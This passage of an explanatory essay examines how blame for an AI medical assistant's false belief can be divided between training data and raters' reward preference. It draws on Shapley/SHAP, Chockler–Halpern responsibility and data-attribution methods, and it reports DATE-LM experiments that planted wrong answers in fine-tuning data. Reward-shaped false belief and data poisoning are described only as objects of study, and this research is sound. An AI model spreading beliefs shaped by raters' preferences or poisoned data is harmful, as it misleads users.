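People who accept that both causes mattered may still want to divide the blame, for example by calling the false belief 60% data and 40% reward. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained in 1974 why such figures often have no meaning. If two people build a wall by each laying bricks, we can count how many each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't say how much of the wall is due to each. Lewontin was writing about genes and environment, but the problem arises whenever the effect of one cause depends on another.

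With the invented rates, the credit each cause gets depends on which one we add first. If we start with neither, adding the praise raises the share of runs with the false belief by 85 percentage points, and then adding the raters' preference raises it by another five. If we add the preference first, it accounts for 85 points and the praise for five. Averaging the two orders gives each cause 45 points, or half the total.

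Now suppose that both causes were needed, so that the rate is 95% with both and 5% otherwise. Whichever cause we add second gets all 90 points, so averaging over the two orders again gives each cause half. The split is therefore "50% data, 50% reward" both when either cause is enough and when both are needed, although neutral raters would lower the rate only from 95% to 90% in the first case and would lower it to 5% in the second.

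SHAP, a popular tool for dividing a prediction among its inputs, also averages over the orders in which inputs can be added. According to Urbaniak and colleagues, it tends to split responsibility for Alice's rejection about evenly between her gender and her credit score, which nobody checked.

They also describe a score that distinguishes the two situations. Hana Chockler and Halpern defined a cause's degree of responsibility as 1 ÷ (k + 1), where k is the number of other variables we must change before the outcome depends on that cause. If either cause was enough, the preference makes a difference only after we remove the praise, so k is 1 and each cause has a responsibility of one half. If both were needed, k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. The scores can add up to 2, so they are not shares of a whole.

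Assigning each cause a percentage of an error makes sense when the causes' effects add up. If the raters' preference raised the assistant's estimate by five points regardless of the rest of its training, we could attribute a third of its 15-point error to that preference. The developer would have to check that the effects add up by varying the data and the reward together.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins showed in 1988 that even a correct count of the extra cases in an exposed group can be smaller than the number of cases the exposure helped to cause, because the exposure may bring forward cases that would have occurred later anyway. If an exposure gave everyone a disease five years early, a study that counted cases only at the end of their lives would find no excess.

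The same thing can happen in a training run. Suppose that 95% of runs with both causes have the false belief by step 2,000. With the praise alone, 20% have it by then and 90% have it by step 10,000. Under the same assumptions as before, the probability that the preference was necessary for the belief is (95 − 20) ÷ 95, or about 79%, at step 2,000 and falls to about 5% by step 10,000. The early start may make no difference to users if the developer releases only the final version, but it matters if the developer stops early or if the belief affects what the model learns in the meantime.

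### Tracing the belief to particular documents

Data attribution methods are meant to identify which training examples were responsible for a model's output. The leave-one-out method removes a single example, retrains the model and measures what changed. This is the but-for test applied to one document at a time, and it misses sources that duplicate one another. If 1,000 pages praise medical AI and any 200 would have been enough to produce the error, removing one page makes no difference, so every page gets a score of zero. Testing every pair would require retraining the model 499,500 times and would still show no effect. Even removing all 1,000 pages would leave the error in place if the raters' preference was enough on its own.

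Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) criticise leave-one-out for other reasons in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods. They think it takes far too much compute for large models, since even approximate versions require hundreds of retrained models, and that it shows too little about how useful a method is in practice.

One of their experiments suggests how redundancy can hide a source. They collected simple facts whose answers were common entities, such as Microsoft or Canada. In half of each entity's training examples, they replaced the right answer with a particular wrong one, such as Google for Microsoft. They mixed these examples with 3,000 unrelated facts and fine-tuned three models. Then they asked the models other questions about the same entities and counted both the right answers and the planted wrong ones.

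| Model | Right answers without → with the training on these facts | Planted answers without → with the training on these facts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 24.2% → 29.3% | 2.3% → 9.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.2% → 57.0% | 0.8% → 13.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% → 37.2% | 1.9% → 43.6% |

The two small models gave more right answers after this training, although half the examples were false. The largest model gained nothing from the correct half, and Jiao and colleagues think it had probably learned many of the facts in pretraining. It did learn the planted false answers, which had little support elsewhere in its training. Each model trained on the true and false examples together, and the false ones probably account for much of the largest model's drop in accuracy, so this isn't a clean test of redundancy. A better test would train another copy of the largest model on the correct examples alone.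 If its accuracy didn't change, leave-one-out would give those examples no credit, even though a model that lacked the facts might have learned them from the same examples.

Many faster methods don't retrain the model. Grad-Sim compares how a training example would change the model's parameters with the change that would make a given output more likely. Two identical pages get the same high score, so the method can find duplicated sources, but a high score doesn't show that removing a page would change the output.

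To test the scores, Jiao and colleagues took questions to which a model had given the planted answer in all five test runs. They removed the ten highest-scoring examples for each entity and retrained. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of planted answers on these questions fell to 1% with Grad-Sim's selection and to between 20% and 33% with the other methods' selections. Some of this drop might have happened anyway, because they had chosen questions the model consistently got wrong. They report no comparison in which they removed random examples and retrained. The gap between Grad-Sim and the other methods is better evidence that its selection mattered.

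These experiments scored only fine-tuning examples. A similar search of the medical assistant's pretraining text might find every page that praised AI, but it would not find the effect of the raters, whose ratings would have produced the same error even without those pages.
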